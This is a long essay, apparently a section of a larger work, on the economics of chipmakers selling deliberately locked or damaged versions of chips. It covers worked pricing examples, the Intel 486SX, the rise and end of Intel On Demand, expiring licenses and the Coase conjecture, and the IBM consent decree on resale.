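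Suppose the chips in the worked example last two years, with their value spread evenly over both, and there are 120 low-value buyers. A chipmaker without a lock would sell full chips for $200 in the second year. A high-value buyer could wait, pay $200 and get $500 of use, so the chipmaker can charge only $700 in the first year. With a permanent cut, it can charge $850. Total surplus still rises, from $102,000 to $120,000, but each high-value buyer is $150 worse off. Total surplus would fall if low-value buyers valued one year with a full chip more than two years with a damaged one.

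A license lock weakens this effect because the chipmaker can still sell upgrades. In the second year, it would be tempted to unlock low-value buyers' chips for $25, the most they would pay. High-value buyers could therefore buy the locked chip and wait for the cheap license. Unless the chipmaker can commit to a higher license price, it can charge only $625 for the full chip in the first year. High-value buyers would then pay less than they would without any lock.

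### Does selling more mean doing more good?

When a seller charges different buyers different prices for the same product, economists can check whether total sales rise. If they don't, total surplus falls. Suppose a theatre charges adults $100 and students $50. An adult who would pay $90 stays at home, while a student who values the seat at $60 goes. Total surplus rises only if the gain from extra sales exceeds the loss from seats going to people who value them less.

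Hausman and MacKie-Mason stress that higher sales are necessary for a gain but don't guarantee one. They trace the basic results to the economist Joan Robinson in 1933 and note that Richard Schmalensee and Varian later formalized and extended them. Varian wrote in the 1997 paper on versioning that price discrimination increases welfare if total output rises. That claim is too strong, and the 2018 slides say only that welfare may increase.

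The test is less useful when quality changes too. McAfee shows that total sales rise whenever a damaged version is profitable for a seller that would otherwise charge its best single price, provided that each customer buys at most one unit and there are buyers at every level of value. The 1,000-buyer example also has buyers at every level of value, and in it sales rise by 15 percent but total surplus falls by about 1 percent. Some of the people who choose the locked chip would otherwise have bought the full one, and the number of chips sold doesn't measure what they lose.

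Varian looks at three effects of versioning: the change in sales, any price cut for high-end buyers, and the loss of quality at the low end, which is hard to measure. An investigator would also need to know what the seller would have charged without the cheap version, which Varian warns is difficult to prove.

Versioning can also improve the best product. In Varian's 1997 model, a company limited to one version may design it for low-value buyers and sell it to everyone. Offering two versions lets the company add features for buyers who will pay for them, so total surplus may rise even if everyone was already buying. A chipmaker that only locks a finished design doesn't provide this benefit.

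### What competition does

If several companies make equivalent chips, none of them can keep selling locked ones, because a rival would offer a full chip at the same price. If competition pushes that price down to the $100 production cost, everyone can buy a full chip for $100.

With 150 low-value buyers, total surplus would be $135,000, and buyers would get all of it. That is only $7,500 more than with the lock, but high-value buyers would pay $750 less. The lock recovers most of the surplus that a monopolist's high price would destroy, but the monopolist keeps most of the benefit.

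But a price of $100 wouldn't pay for designing the chip. *Price Discrimination and Competition* (Stole, 2007) explains that price discrimination cannot exist under perfect competition, but that companies with fixed costs may price above marginal cost and discriminate while making no long-run profit. So a locked chip is evidence that its maker has some control over prices, but not that it earns monopoly profits. Stole also notes that an industry's profits may fall if all its companies start discriminating, since they may compete harder on price.

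Competition between a few companies may not get rid of damaged versions. *Competitive Provision of Digital Goods* (Sartori, 2018) models companies that make an irreversible investment in quality before they compete. The monopoly outcome, including its damaged versions, is one of several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no company would gain by changing only its own plan. According to *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026), a monopolist also invests too little in its best product, and competition makes that problem worse. Both papers are about digital goods, which cost nothing to copy, so their results may not apply to chips.

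### Why people think locks are unfair

A lock can leave buyers better off and still make them angry. Gershoff, Kivetz and Keinan (2011) ran experiments for *Consumer Response to Versioning* to test whether people object to how a company makes its cheaper version, even when the product is the same.

The first experiment was based on IBM's slow printer. The researchers asked 76 people to choose between two brands of printer that both printed 15 pages a minute. One brand also made a model that printed 24 pages a minute. Some participants read that this brand added a chip to its slow printer to speed it up, others read that it added a chip to its fast printer to slow it down, and a third group read nothing about how the printers were made.

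Participants rated how unfair, unethical and unacceptable the process was on 7-point scales. The average rating was 4.7 when the printer had been slowed down, 3.4 when it had been sped up and 3.3 when participants were given no information. Slowing the printer down also shifted preference towards the rival brand, from an average of 5.1 to 9.2 on a 13-point scale where higher numbers favoured the rival.

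The other five experiments tested what makes people more or less likely to object. These are the ratings for degraded products:

| Product | Participants | Rated more unfair | Rated less unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 135 | No mention of whether the practice is common: 5.0 | Described as common in the industry: 4.1 |
| MP3 player | 90 | Both versions have the same colour case: 5.8 | Different colours: 4.9 |
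| MP3 player | 84 | Memory chip disconnected but left inside: 4.7 | Memory chip removed and destroyed: 3.7 |
| Printer | 203 | Both versions on the same shelf: 5.4 | Sold in different shops: 4.3 |
| DVD player | 77 | Degraded at the last step of production: 5.2 | Degraded at an early step: 4.5 |

Gershoff and colleagues explain the results in two ways. People expect a better product to cost more to make, so spending extra to produce a worse one violates a norm. They also object more when the worse version closely resembles the better one.

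The experiment with the disconnected memory chip is the most relevant to dormant capacity. People thought destroying the chip was fairer than leaving it in place, even though destroying it was more wasteful and both players looked the same and had the same usable memory. So they weren't just objecting to waste or judging only what the buyer received. They seem to mind more when the feature the buyer can't use is still in the product.

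This suggests a license lock might seem less fair than removing a circuit, but none of the experiments offered a paid unlock. Participants also weren't told that a company might be unable to sell a cheap version profitably without degrading it, and Gershoff and colleagues suggest studying how much that knowledge would matter. Most of the samples consisted of people from universities judging consumer gadgets, so the results may not apply to companies buying data-center chips.

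Resentment can still affect welfare by changing what people buy. In the market with 150 low-value buyers, the lock stops being profitable if more than 90 of them refuse to buy a locked chip. A company may also face legal costs. Verizon paid more than $10 million to settle a class action lawsuit after it disabled most of the Bluetooth features on a Motorola phone.

### Paying for what you already own

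Intel faced a similar complaint in 2010, when it sold a $50 code that unlocked parts of its Pentium G6951 processor. Critics objected to paying for things the chip could already do.

Economists would reply that the buyer didn't pay for the locked capacity. In the worked example, a locked chip costs $350 and a full one costs $850. The chipmaker could instead sell everyone a locked chip for $350 and charge $500 for a license to unlock it, and a full chip would still cost $850. If locks were banned and the market had 150 low-value buyers, the chipmaker would charge $1,000 for a full chip and those buyers would buy nothing.

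The complaint is right that locking is wasteful. Once the chipmaker has sold the locked chips, unlocking them would cost almost nothing and be worth $50 to each low-value buyer. But if customers expected free unlocking, high-value buyers would buy the locked chip too, and the chipmaker would have no reason to sell it so cheaply.

Companies can also say that they need the extra revenue to pay for developing the product. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Policy*, tell sellers that they can always make this argument, which "may even be true". If the chip in the example cost $100,000 to design, a company facing 150 low-value buyers would lose money without the lock and make $12,500 with it. Without the lock, it wouldn't develop the chip, so even high-value buyers couldn't buy one.

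With 400 low-value buyers, neither reply works. Without the lock, the chipmaker would earn $150,000, enough to cover the same design cost, and every buyer would have a full chip for $400.

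## Why build one chip and lock it, instead of building several?

In the worked example, the chipmaker makes every chip with all its features and then locks some of them. It could instead design a second, smaller chip without the extra features. Each smaller chip would use less silicon and so cost less to make, and no buyer would own parts they couldn't use. But the chipmaker would have to pay for two designs.

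### When a second design pays

Designing a chip has a large fixed cost. Engineers have to lay out the circuits and test them, and the factory needs a set of masks, the patterned plates that print each layer of the chip. The company pays for this once, however many chips it sells. Suppose a second design costs F and saves s dollars of silicon on each cheap chip, and the company expects to sell N cheap chips. The second design is worth making only if

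s × N > F

The saving depends on the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest maker of advanced chips for other companies. The research firm TrendForce cites estimates of $20,000 to $27,000 for a wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and about $30,000 for one made with its newer 2-nanometre process.

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm². Suppose 50,000 mm² ends up in chips the company can sell, and it loses the rest at the edges or to defects. At $30,000 a wafer, each usable square millimetre costs 60 cents, so a 25 mm² feature adds $15 to a chip's cost. If a second design cost $60 million (an invented figure), the company would have to sell 4 million cheap chips to justify leaving that feature out. If it could leave out 250 mm², it would need to sell only 400,000.

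So it makes sense to lock small features but to design a separate chip without the large ones. Intel's Xeon 6 server processors fit this pattern. The Next Platform's *Intel Rounds Out “Granite Rapids” Xeon 6 With A Slew Of Chips* describes three designs for the tile, the piece of silicon that holds a processor's cores. Each core runs its own stream of instructions, and the three designs have 16, 44 and 48 cores. Intel joins two or three of the 44-core tiles to make its larger processors. For its smallest ones, it could have switched off 32 cores on the 48-core tile, but it paid for a separate 16-core design. The accelerators, small circuits that speed up particular jobs, are on input/output tiles that go into every processor in the range.

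Higher wafer prices strengthen the case for a second design. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) describes reported plans by TSMC to charge 5 to 10 percent more for advanced processes in 2027. Customers who want more high-performance chips than they first ordered would pay another 10 to 15 percent. If wafers cost 25 percent more, the 25 mm² feature would add $18.75 to each chip, and the company would need to sell 3.2 million cheap chips, instead of 4 million, to recover the cost of a second design.

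When a company can't get enough wafers, idle silicon costs it more than the wafer price, because it could have used that silicon for something else. According to 董's 2026 article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, TSMC's advanced production lines are full, and Apple and Nvidia have booked almost all of its 2- and 3-nanometre output.

AMD had too little manufacturing capacity when it began selling its own version of Intel's 486 processor. MicroDesign Resources (1993) reported that AMD would start with the full 486DX and a faster model, and would put off the less profitable 486SX until it could make more chips. Tredennick (1991), in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, listed Intel's prices as $588 for the 486DX and $258 for the 486SX, and noted that Intel made both from essentially the same silicon. At those prices, a company that could sell every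 DX it made would lose $330 of revenue each time it sold one as an SX, which may be why AMD delayed the SX.

### Selling chips with broken parts

Binning gives chipmakers another reason to sell several versions of one design. A tiny defect can ruin one part of a chip and leave the rest working. If the company can switch off the bad part, it can still sell the chip.

The larger Xeon 6 processors seem to have spare cores for this purpose. SemiAccurate's *Intel Launches 8-Channel Granite Rapids as Xeon 6 6700/6500* (2025) reports that the two-tile version has up to 86 cores, or 43 per tile. The Next Platform, however, counts 44 on each tile. The three-tile version has room for 132 cores and sells with up to 128. Intel refused to tell SemiAccurate how many cores were on a tile, so the reason for the difference is inferred.

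Promising one core fewer can greatly increase the number of tiles Intel can use. If each core had a 1 percent chance of a defect, only 64 percent of tiles would have all 44 cores working, but 93 percent would have at least 43, so Intel could use over 40 percent more tiles. Most buyers would have a working core that Intel had switched off, and the rest would have a broken one.

A chipmaker may not have enough rejects to supply a whole product line, though. In the worked example, each chip costs $100 to make, and 150 low-value buyers would each pay $350 for a locked one. Suppose the chipmaker has only 20 rejects whose extra features don't work. Selling them would bring in $7,000. But if it had to cut the full chip's price from $1,000 to $850 to keep its 100 high-value buyers, it would lose $15,000, so it would do better to throw the rejects away.

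If the chipmaker also locks 130 working chips, it can serve all 150 low-value buyers, and its profit rises by $24,500. That is $2,000 more than it would gain by locking 150 working chips, because it has already paid for the rejects. Rejects alone may not justify a cheap version, but they reduce the cost of supplying one. As a factory gains experience and produces fewer rejects, the chipmaker has to lock more working chips to meet the same demand.

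### Deciding the version late

With one design, a chipmaker can also wait for orders before deciding how many chips to lock. Suppose it knows that it will have 1,000 buyers and that between 400 and 600 of them will want the full chip. With two designs, it has to make 600 of each to be sure of serving everyone, so it will have 200 chips left over. With one design, it can make 1,000 chips and lock as many as the orders require.

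A permanent cut provides most of this benefit if the chipmaker can make it just before shipping. A license lock can delay the choice of version even longer, by leaving it to a distributor or the final owner. This was part of the appeal of Intel On Demand, which sold feature licenses for Xeon processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Officially Introduces Pay-As-You-Go Chip Licensing* explained that Intel could sell fewer models and let customers activate features later. The first generation with On Demand still had 52 models. ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* jokingly called this range "slim", since Intel would otherwise have needed a separate model for each combination of accelerators.

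### How Intel made the 486SX

The 486SX, a cheaper version of the 486DX, had no working floating-point unit. Its history involves most of these considerations. The main dispute is whether Intel first made it from rejected 486DX chips or from working ones.

The most detailed evidence is a comment under the OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* from someone who says they were the product engineer for the first two versions of the SX. According to this person, Intel disabled the floating-point unit with a bond wire, one of the fine wires that connect a chip to its package, and never tested the unit. They say that few chips were defective and that Intel wanted to sell to the low end of the market without lowering the price of the DX, mainly because of competition from AMD.

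The engineer also gives technical reasons to doubt the story about rejects. A defect would rarely break the floating-point unit and nothing else, and Intel couldn't be sure that a chip with an unknown defect would remain reliable. Intel used lasers to cut circuits only on engineering samples, which contradicts the familiar account that it laser-cut the connections on each SX.

This person says they also wrote the earlier Wikipedia comments that supported the deliberate-damage explanation, so both accounts come from one witness. Another commenter disagrees, recalling that Intel's 1990 presentations on testing suggested it would sell partly defective chips with the faulty features switched off. The engineer's account is more convincing because it is specific and explains why the SX appeared so late, but Intel could still have sold some rejects as well.

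The sources agree that Intel later stopped putting the floating-point unit in SX chips. The OS/2 Museum found that SX chips from 1991 and early 1992 were the same size as DX chips, while those from about late 1992 were smaller. The order of events is less certain. The engineer remembers two versions with a disabled unit, the second made with a newer process that printed finer circuits, and then a third without the unit. But another commenter opened two chips made with the older process and found no floating-point unit in either.

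The change fits the break-even rule. Intel could launch the SX quickly by disabling part of an existing design, and once it was selling the chip in large numbers, a smaller design could pay for itself. Without Intel's sales figures and design costs, we can't check whether this was the reason.

Intel may have had to decide during production which chips to sell as SXs. Each chip could report an identification number, which differed between the two versions, and the OS/2 Museum found no evidence that Intel could change it after production.

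Customers who bought an SX and later needed floating-point arithmetic could buy the 487SX upgrade. O'Reilly's *486 Flavors* explains that this was a complete 486, although Intel presented it as an added coprocessor. Once installed, it signalled the SX to disconnect itself and ran the whole computer, leaving the customer with a second, idle processor.

This was an expensive way to upgrade. The 487SX cost $799, so the two chips together cost $1,057, compared with $588 for a DX. An SX owner would have saved $211 by putting a DX in the upgrade socket, but it didn't fit. The 487SX had an extra pin, which the OS/2 Museum says had no electrical function. When Intel later sold faster upgrade chips for the same socket, Microprocessor Report's *Intel Announces DX OverDrive Processors* noted that their pin layout had also been arbitrarily changed to make them incompatible with the DX version. Like Sharp's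 plastic cover, the socket kept customers from getting the better product cheaply.

### A permanent cut or a license

A feature license would have let SX owners switch on the floating-point unit they already had. Intel wouldn't have needed to make a second chip, so it could have charged less than $799 and still earned more from each upgrade. But customers who pay for a license expect the feature to work, so Intel would have had to test every floating-point unit before selling the chip and exclude any chips whose unit was defective.

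| | Permanent cut | License lock |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the disabled part | May be defective | Must work |
| When someone chooses the version | Before the sale | Before or after the sale |
| How a customer upgrades | Buys another chip | Buys a license |
| Work after the sale | None | Issuing, recording and moving licenses |

The main attraction of a license lock is the extra revenue from upgrades. Suppose 15 of the 150 low-value buyers in the worked example later find a use for the locked features, so that the full chip is worth $1,000 to them and the locked one $500. If the features had been permanently disabled, these buyers would have to spend $850 on a new chip to gain $500 of value, so they wouldn't upgrade unless they could sell the old chip for more than $350. With a license lock, each of them would pay up to $500 for a license, and the chipmaker would earn up to $7,500 at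 almost no production cost.

Spread over all 150 locked chips, that is $50 each. The license lock is therefore better than the permanent cut only if it adds less than $50 to the cost of each locked chip. In general, it pays if

(share of buyers who upgrade) × (price of a license) > (extra cost per locked chip)

If only 2 percent of buyers upgraded, the limit in this example would be $10.

Some license revenue may only replace revenue from selling the full chip. A buyer who isn't sure they'll need a feature might buy the full chip to be safe. If they can license the feature later, they can buy the locked chip and wait until the need is clear. This helps the buyer, but the chipmaker gets paid for the feature later, and sometimes not at all. Buyers may also wait, hoping the license will get cheaper.

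The extra cost includes security. Someone who wants to undo a permanent cut has to repair each chip, if that is possible at all. A license lock has to accept valid licenses and reject forged ones for as long as the chip is in use, and anyone who obtained the secret signing key could unlock many chips. According to Intel's technical documentation for On Demand (Intel, 2022), each license contains the unique inventory number of the processor it unlocks, so a customer can't copy it to another one. Someone can try only a limited number of invalid licenses before having to restart the processor. The processor can also produce a signed record of its licenses and usage, so that Intel or a server company can check them.

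Customers have to do extra work too. According to Lenovo's instructions, a customer who orders a feature for one of its servers receives an authorization code by email. An administrator then reads the processor's inventory number and enters it on a website, along with the code and the server's model and serial number, to get an activation key. Customers with several keys must install them in the order they acquired them. If a processor fails, the administrator has to note its number before removing it, then get a new key to move the features to the replacement. All the processors in a server must also have the same licensed features, according to Lenovo's introduction to Intel On Demand.

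A license lock may also anger customers more than a permanent cut would. The experiments on fairness suggest this, though none of them tested a license.

### What Intel On Demand sold

Intel launched On Demand with its fourth-generation Xeon processors, code-named Sapphire Rapids. The trade publication HPCwire reported that 36 of the 52 models supported it, and that those models cost from $624 to $10,710 before any licenses. Intel left On Demand out of the Xeon Max chips for supercomputers. The industry analyst Jim McGregor said customers for those chips need the accelerators and fast memory from the start, rather than as optional upgrades.

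These were the features that customers could unlock:

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Compresses and encrypts data |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Distributes work among the cores |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves and transforms data |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database queries |
| Software Guard Extensions | Protects private areas of memory from other software |
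| Virtual RAID on CPU (fifth generation only) | Makes several storage drives work as one |

Intel could offer these choices with only a few kinds of silicon, and ServeTheHome describes two main layouts. The smaller was a single piece of silicon with two QuickAssist units, two load balancers and one of each of the other two accelerators. The larger joined four tiles, each with one accelerator of each type. The most expensive model, at about $17,000, had everything switched on.

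Intel offered metered use as well as one-time activation. According to Intel's documentation, a meter in the processor counted the time the processor was powered on and kept separate counts for individual features, normally in seconds. Intel listed Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and phoenixNAP as providers of metered use, while Supermicro and others sold only one-time activation.

Intel mainly argued that buyers don't know at first which accelerators they will need. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at Intel, told reporters that software developers need time to adapt their programs to an accelerator, so customers could wait to pay for it until their software was ready. Intel also told ServeTheHome that customers wanted to replace large purchases with running costs. Lisa Spelman, who led the Xeon business, described On Demand as a chance to develop a new business model, after trials with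 some customers on the previous two generations.

These are good reasons to prefer a license lock to a permanent cut. But selling unlocks later would bring in much revenue only if many customers started without a feature, found they needed it, and had no cheaper way to get it.

### Why On Demand ended

Intel apparently never announced the end of On Demand. It archived the code repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and also removed most of its web pages about the program, according to TechRadar. On a remaining support page, Intel still tells owners of fifth-generation Xeons to check whether their model can use On Demand.

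The archived repository is weak evidence by itself, because Tom's Hardware reported that Intel was archiving many open-source projects at the time as it restructured and cut costs. The absence of On Demand from Xeon 6 is stronger evidence. Intel launched the first Xeon 6 processors, which had many cores, in 2024 and smaller ones in February 2025, well before it archived the code.

Joseph Byrne of the research firm TechInsights had predicted this soon after the launch, arguing in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* that the administrative work would cause the program to fade away. He wrote that small customers wouldn't put up with the work, and that large customers could spread its cost over many servers but didn't need to upgrade them later.

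Lenovo's instructions support the first half of this argument, since a company with a few servers would have to learn the whole procedure for a handful of processors. A large company could automate the procedure, and Intel provided software for ordering and installing licenses. That company would still have to decide whether the license was worth buying.

TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator* says that Intel ended the program partly because it made little sense for the largest cloud companies to pay extra fees on processors they had already bought. TechRadar says that cloud buyers refused to pay. Neither report names a customer or gives sales figures, but the explanation is plausible, because a company that buys thousands of servers can test its software on a few of them before it orders the rest. HotHardware points out that customers could also buy a fully enabled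 processor at the start.

Competition would have made the licenses harder to sell. AMD, Intel's main rival, didn't charge separately for features on its server processors. ServeTheHome thought On Demand suited the period when Intel had more than 97 percent of the server market, and that some customers would now turn to AMD. It also noted that customers could buy separate cards that did the same work as some of the accelerators, especially QuickAssist. The price of such a card limited what Intel could charge for a license, even for customers who would never switch to AMD.

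Intel may also have priced the locked processors too high to attract new buyers. ServeTheHome observed that Intel wasn't discounting its Xeons to sell licenses later, and judged that it aimed to earn more from each customer rather than gain market share. If that is right, On Demand brought in few new buyers, who were the main source of profit in the worked example, and had to rely on upgrades.

The locks may have reduced demand for the accelerators. Programmers have little reason to adapt their software to a circuit that few customers can use, and customers won't buy a license until the software is ready. One reader of ServeTheHome's review argued that On Demand would make the accelerators' failure a self-fulfilling prophecy. McAfee's model leaves this problem out because it treats what each buyer would pay as fixed. The problem matters less for floating-point arithmetic or printing speed,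 which customers could use without waiting for new software.

Many people disliked Intel's On Demand program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* says the main criticism was that customers seemed to be paying for the same features twice. Byrne compared the program to BMW's heated seats, which BMW had installed in every car but would switch on only for drivers who paid. Byrne noted that Intel had sold chips with disabled features for years, so the offer to unlock them was what upset people. But Byrne didn't think the backlash would decide the program's fate, and there is no evidence of how many sales Intel lost because of it.

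The evidence suggests that too few customers wanted to upgrade at prices high enough to cover the work. Administrative costs made this worse for small customers, and alternatives limited what large ones would pay. Without Intel's sales figures, it is impossible to say which mattered most. The outcome is consistent with the rule for license locks, but it is a weak test of the theory of damaged goods, because a company can sell damaged goods without offering any upgrades.

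### Fixed versions continue

Intel still sells versions of its chips with parts switched off. In the Xeon 6 SoC, a processor for equipment such as mobile phone networks, ServeTheHome found that every model had at least one working QuickAssist unit and some had two. All of them seemed to have the load balancer and the Data Streaming Accelerator, but only some had a working circuit for converting video. Another reader of the Sapphire Rapids review had suggested something similar, in which Intel would leave one of each accelerator working in every model so that customers would start using them, and could then sell licenses to unlock the rest.

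Intel also makes some cheaper Xeons from a design for personal computers. According to xpu.pub's *Xeon 6P with 1 computing tile*, Intel disables the smaller, less powerful cores and switches on error correction for memory, which servers often need. Intel can then sell a different product without paying for a new design. It chooses which parts will work before it sells the chip, so neither side has a license to manage afterwards.

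## Why might a chipmaker want a license that expires?

A license that expires takes more work than a permanent one because the chipmaker has to keep issuing renewals. But it also lets the chipmaker charge for a chip one year at a time, which can earn more than selling the chip outright. Coase (1972) explained why in *Durability and Monopoly*, and his reasoning applies to any durable good. A monopolist first sells to the customers who will pay the most, and can then earn a little more by cutting the price for everyone else. Customers who expect the price cut won't pay the high price at the start, so the company competes with its own future sales.

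### Renting and selling the same machine

Coase made the argument in words. Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, turned it into a model with two periods, which the lecture notes *Durable Good Monopoly* work through. Suppose a machine lasts two years and costs nothing to make. There are 100 customers, and the most they would pay for a year's use ranges evenly from $0 to $100. If q machines are in use, the price of a year's use is therefore

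p = 100 − q

A company that rents out q machines earns q × (100 − q) dollars a year, which is highest when q is 50. It therefore rents 50 machines at $50 each, earning $2,500 a year, or $5,000 over two years.

The company could earn the same by selling 50 machines for $100 each in the first year and never selling another. But in the second year, 50 customers still have no machine, and it could earn another $625 by selling to 25 of them at $25 each. A customer who values each year's use at $50 gains nothing by paying $100 now, and would gain $25 by waiting for the lower price.

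To find the best the company can do, start with the second year and work backwards:

1. Suppose the company has sold q₁ machines in the first year. The remaining customers value a year's use at up to 100 − q₁. The company earns most by charging half of that, so p₂ = (100 − q₁)/2, and it sells q₂ = (100 − q₁)/2 machines.
2. The last customer to buy in the first year values each year's use at 100 − q₁. Buying early gives them one more year of use than waiting, so they will pay the value of that year plus the second-year price. This makes p₁ = (100 − q₁) + p₂, or 1.5 × (100 − q₁).
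3. The company's total profit is 1.5 × q₁ × (100 − q₁) + (100 − q₁)²/4, which is highest when q₁ is 40.

| | First year | Second year | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 50 at $50 | 50 at $50 | $5,000 |
| Sell, with a binding promise to stop | 50 at $100 | None | $5,000 |
| Sell, with no such promise | 40 at $90 | 30 at $30 | $4,500 |

Renting removes the temptation because the company still owns the machines. If it rented out 25 more in the second year, the rent on all 75 would fall to $25, and its income that year would drop from $2,500 to $1,875. If it had sold the first 50, their owners would bear the loss from the lower rent on those machines.

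The company gains $500 by renting instead of selling, at its customers' expense. Their total gain falls from $3,250 to $2,500, partly because fewer of them have a machine in the second year.

Coase went further and concluded that if the machine lasts forever and the company can change its price very often, the price falls almost immediately to the cost of production. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

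### From rental to license

An expiring license lets a chipmaker charge rent on hardware the customer owns. In the example, the company could sell each machine with a one-year license for $50 and charge another $50 to renew it. Intel's metered plan for On Demand did something similar for a few features of a processor.

The license has to be short. Orbach notes in *The Durapolist Puzzle* (2004) that Coase thought leasing would help only if the leases were fairly short, because a long lease is much like a sale. Coase also saw that making a product wear out sooner has a similar effect. Bulow's *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986) shows that monopolists prefer products with uneconomically short lives. A license can shorten a chip's useful life without making the hardware worse, and the chipmaker can extend that life at almost no cost.

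Orbach describes a biological version of this lock. The seed company Monsanto tried for years to stop farmers from saving seed for the next season, but its contracts were too expensive to enforce. In 1998, it agreed to buy a company with a patent on a technique that kept saved seed from germinating. After public protests, antitrust suits and a sharp fall in its market value, Monsanto said in October 1999 that it would not sell seeds with this trait.

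A customer that has built software and a data center around a chip can't easily switch if the renewal price goes up, so it would want a contract that fixed the price in advance. It would also consider the expected fees before buying. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, written for a 1990s case about IBM, reported that buyers of large computers worked out lifetime costs, including future repairs, before choosing one. Buyers like these would pay less for a chip with renewal fees, so the fees wouldn't simply add to the chipmaker's income.

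### Damaged versions as a promise

Permanently reducing a product's quality is another way to deal with Coase's problem. Hahn finds that damaged versions can be profitable for durable goods where they wouldn't be for other goods, because selling a damaged version early removes the reason to cut the price later.

Suppose the chip that costs $100 to make has 100 high-value buyers who would pay $1,000 for the full version and 120 low-value buyers who would pay $400. Suppose also that a weak lock leaves the locked chip worth $700 to high-value buyers and $350 to low-value buyers. The chipmaker can then charge at most $650 for the full chip and $350 for the locked one, and it earns $85,000. If it had only one chance to sell, it would earn more by offering just the full chip at $1,000, which would bring in $90,000 after production costs.

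Now suppose the chips last two years, as in the earlier example of a permanent cut. Without a locked version, the chipmaker would earn $72,000 by charging $700 in the first year and $200 in the second. Adding the locked version raises its profit by $13,000, although the same lock would have lost money if the chipmaker could sell only once.

This works only if customers who own a damaged version can't upgrade later. *Damaged durable goods, upgrades, and the coase conjecture* finds that if they can, the damaged version no longer works as a commitment and the Coase conjecture still holds. Permanent feature licenses have this problem because the chipmaker is tempted to sell cheap upgrades later, as the earlier two-year example showed.

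Licenses that expire can solve this problem. With the stronger lock from the original example, the locked features are worth $250 a year to a high-value buyer and $25 a year to a low-value buyer. If licenses last one year, high-value buyers have to keep renewing. Charging everybody $25 would then bring in $5,500 a year, while charging high-value buyers $250 would bring in $25,000, so the chipmaker has no reason to cut the price.

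### When selling works well enough

In *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, Waldman (2004) doubts that Coase's pricing problem is common in practice, because sellers can often promise not to cut prices. In the two-year example, the company could sell 50 machines at $100 and promise to refund the difference if it later charged less than $50. Selling 25 more at $25 would then earn $625 but cost $1,250 in refunds. Such a promise is harder to enforce if the company can offer secret discounts or bring out a slightly different product.

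A seller can also rely on its reputation. If customers would respond to one price cut by expecting further cuts, the seller may earn more by keeping its price high. This is more plausible for a chipmaker that releases new products regularly than for a company with only one product.

Growing demand also reduces the gain from renting. Suppose another 100 customers, with the same range of values, arrive in the second year. The company then has less reason to cut its price, so its best second-year price is about $39 instead of $30. Renting would earn $7,500 and selling about $7,220, so renting adds 4 percent to profit, compared with 11 percent when demand doesn't grow.

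Fast technical progress has two opposing effects. If next year's machine makes this year's worthless, customers have to buy again, so the company can sell 50 machines at $50 each year, as if it were renting them. But the company may be tempted to launch new products that make its old ones less valuable, and customers who expect this will pay less for the old ones. Waldman thinks this problem is more common than Coase's, because it is hard to write a contract about future research or product launches. Leasing usually solves it, and a short license should as well.

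Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, proves that a seller produces more slowly when each extra unit costs more than the last, and that Coase's result holds only if the cost of an extra unit is constant. So a shortage of wafers would help a chipmaker keep up the price of new chips, but not the price of feature licenses, since unlocking another chip costs almost nothing.

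Selling can even be more profitable than renting when a company has only a few customers. Suppose one customer values a year's use of a machine at $100 and the only other customer values it at $40. Renting to the first customer earns $200 over two years. If the company instead asks $200 for the machine, the first customer gains nothing by waiting, because the company will keep its price high until that customer buys. The company can then sell a second machine to the other customer for $40, earning $240 in total. This assumes that the company sets the price and customers can only accept or refuse, but large customers may be able to bargain.

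The threat of a new competitor also makes selling more attractive. Bucovetsky and Chilton (1986), in *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry*, find that a monopolist who would otherwise rent out everything should sell some of its output if a rival may enter. This is probably because customers who already own a machine have less need for the rival's.

### Control over resale

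A chipmaker that controls renewals also has some control over resale. Anyone who buys a used chip with an expired license needs a new license, and the chipmaker can charge for it or refuse to issue it.

A chipmaker wouldn't necessarily want to discourage resale. The economist Peter Swan argued that a monopolist has no reason to, because customers pay more for a new product if they can sell it later. Waldman replied that used products also compete with new ones, much as a damaged version competes with the full one.

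Suppose a chip costs $100 to make and lasts two years. One hundred high-value buyers would each pay $500 for a year with a new chip or $200 for a year with a used one. Another 100 buyers would each pay $80 for a year with a used chip, but wouldn't pay enough for a new one to cover its cost. If resale is easy, used chips sell for $80 and the chipmaker can charge $460 for new ones, because a high-value buyer who pays that and resells after a year gains $120, the same as from buying a used chip. The chipmaker's profit is $36,000 a year.

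If the chipmaker instead sells one-year licenses and refuses to renew them, it can charge $500 and earn $40,000 a year. High-value buyers lose their $120 gain. The other 100 buyers get no chip, although 100 working chips go to waste each year.

### What IBM had to change

According to Orbach, American courts have usually condemned practices that cripple second-hand markets. In 1953, a court ruled against United Shoe Machinery, which leased its machines and refused to sell them. The judge wrote that this system "makes impossible a second-hand market in its own machines". Waldman points out that the leases ran for 17 years, too long to solve Coase's problem, and thinks the company was trying to keep used machines off the market.

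The government had sued IBM in 1952 for monopolizing the market for tabulating machines, which processed data on punched cards. IBM settled in 1956 by agreeing to a court order, known as a consent decree, without a trial or an admission of guilt. The decree also covered computers, although the government had not accused IBM of breaking the law in that market. *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), as a federal court in New York entered it, included these terms:

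- IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, and the terms of sale could not be substantially better for IBM than the terms of the lease.
- IBM could take back used machines from their owners only as trade-ins or as credit towards a customer's bills. It then had to offer them to second-hand dealers.
- For ten years, IBM could not lease a standard machine for longer than a year unless the customer could leave after one year, with no more than three months' notice.

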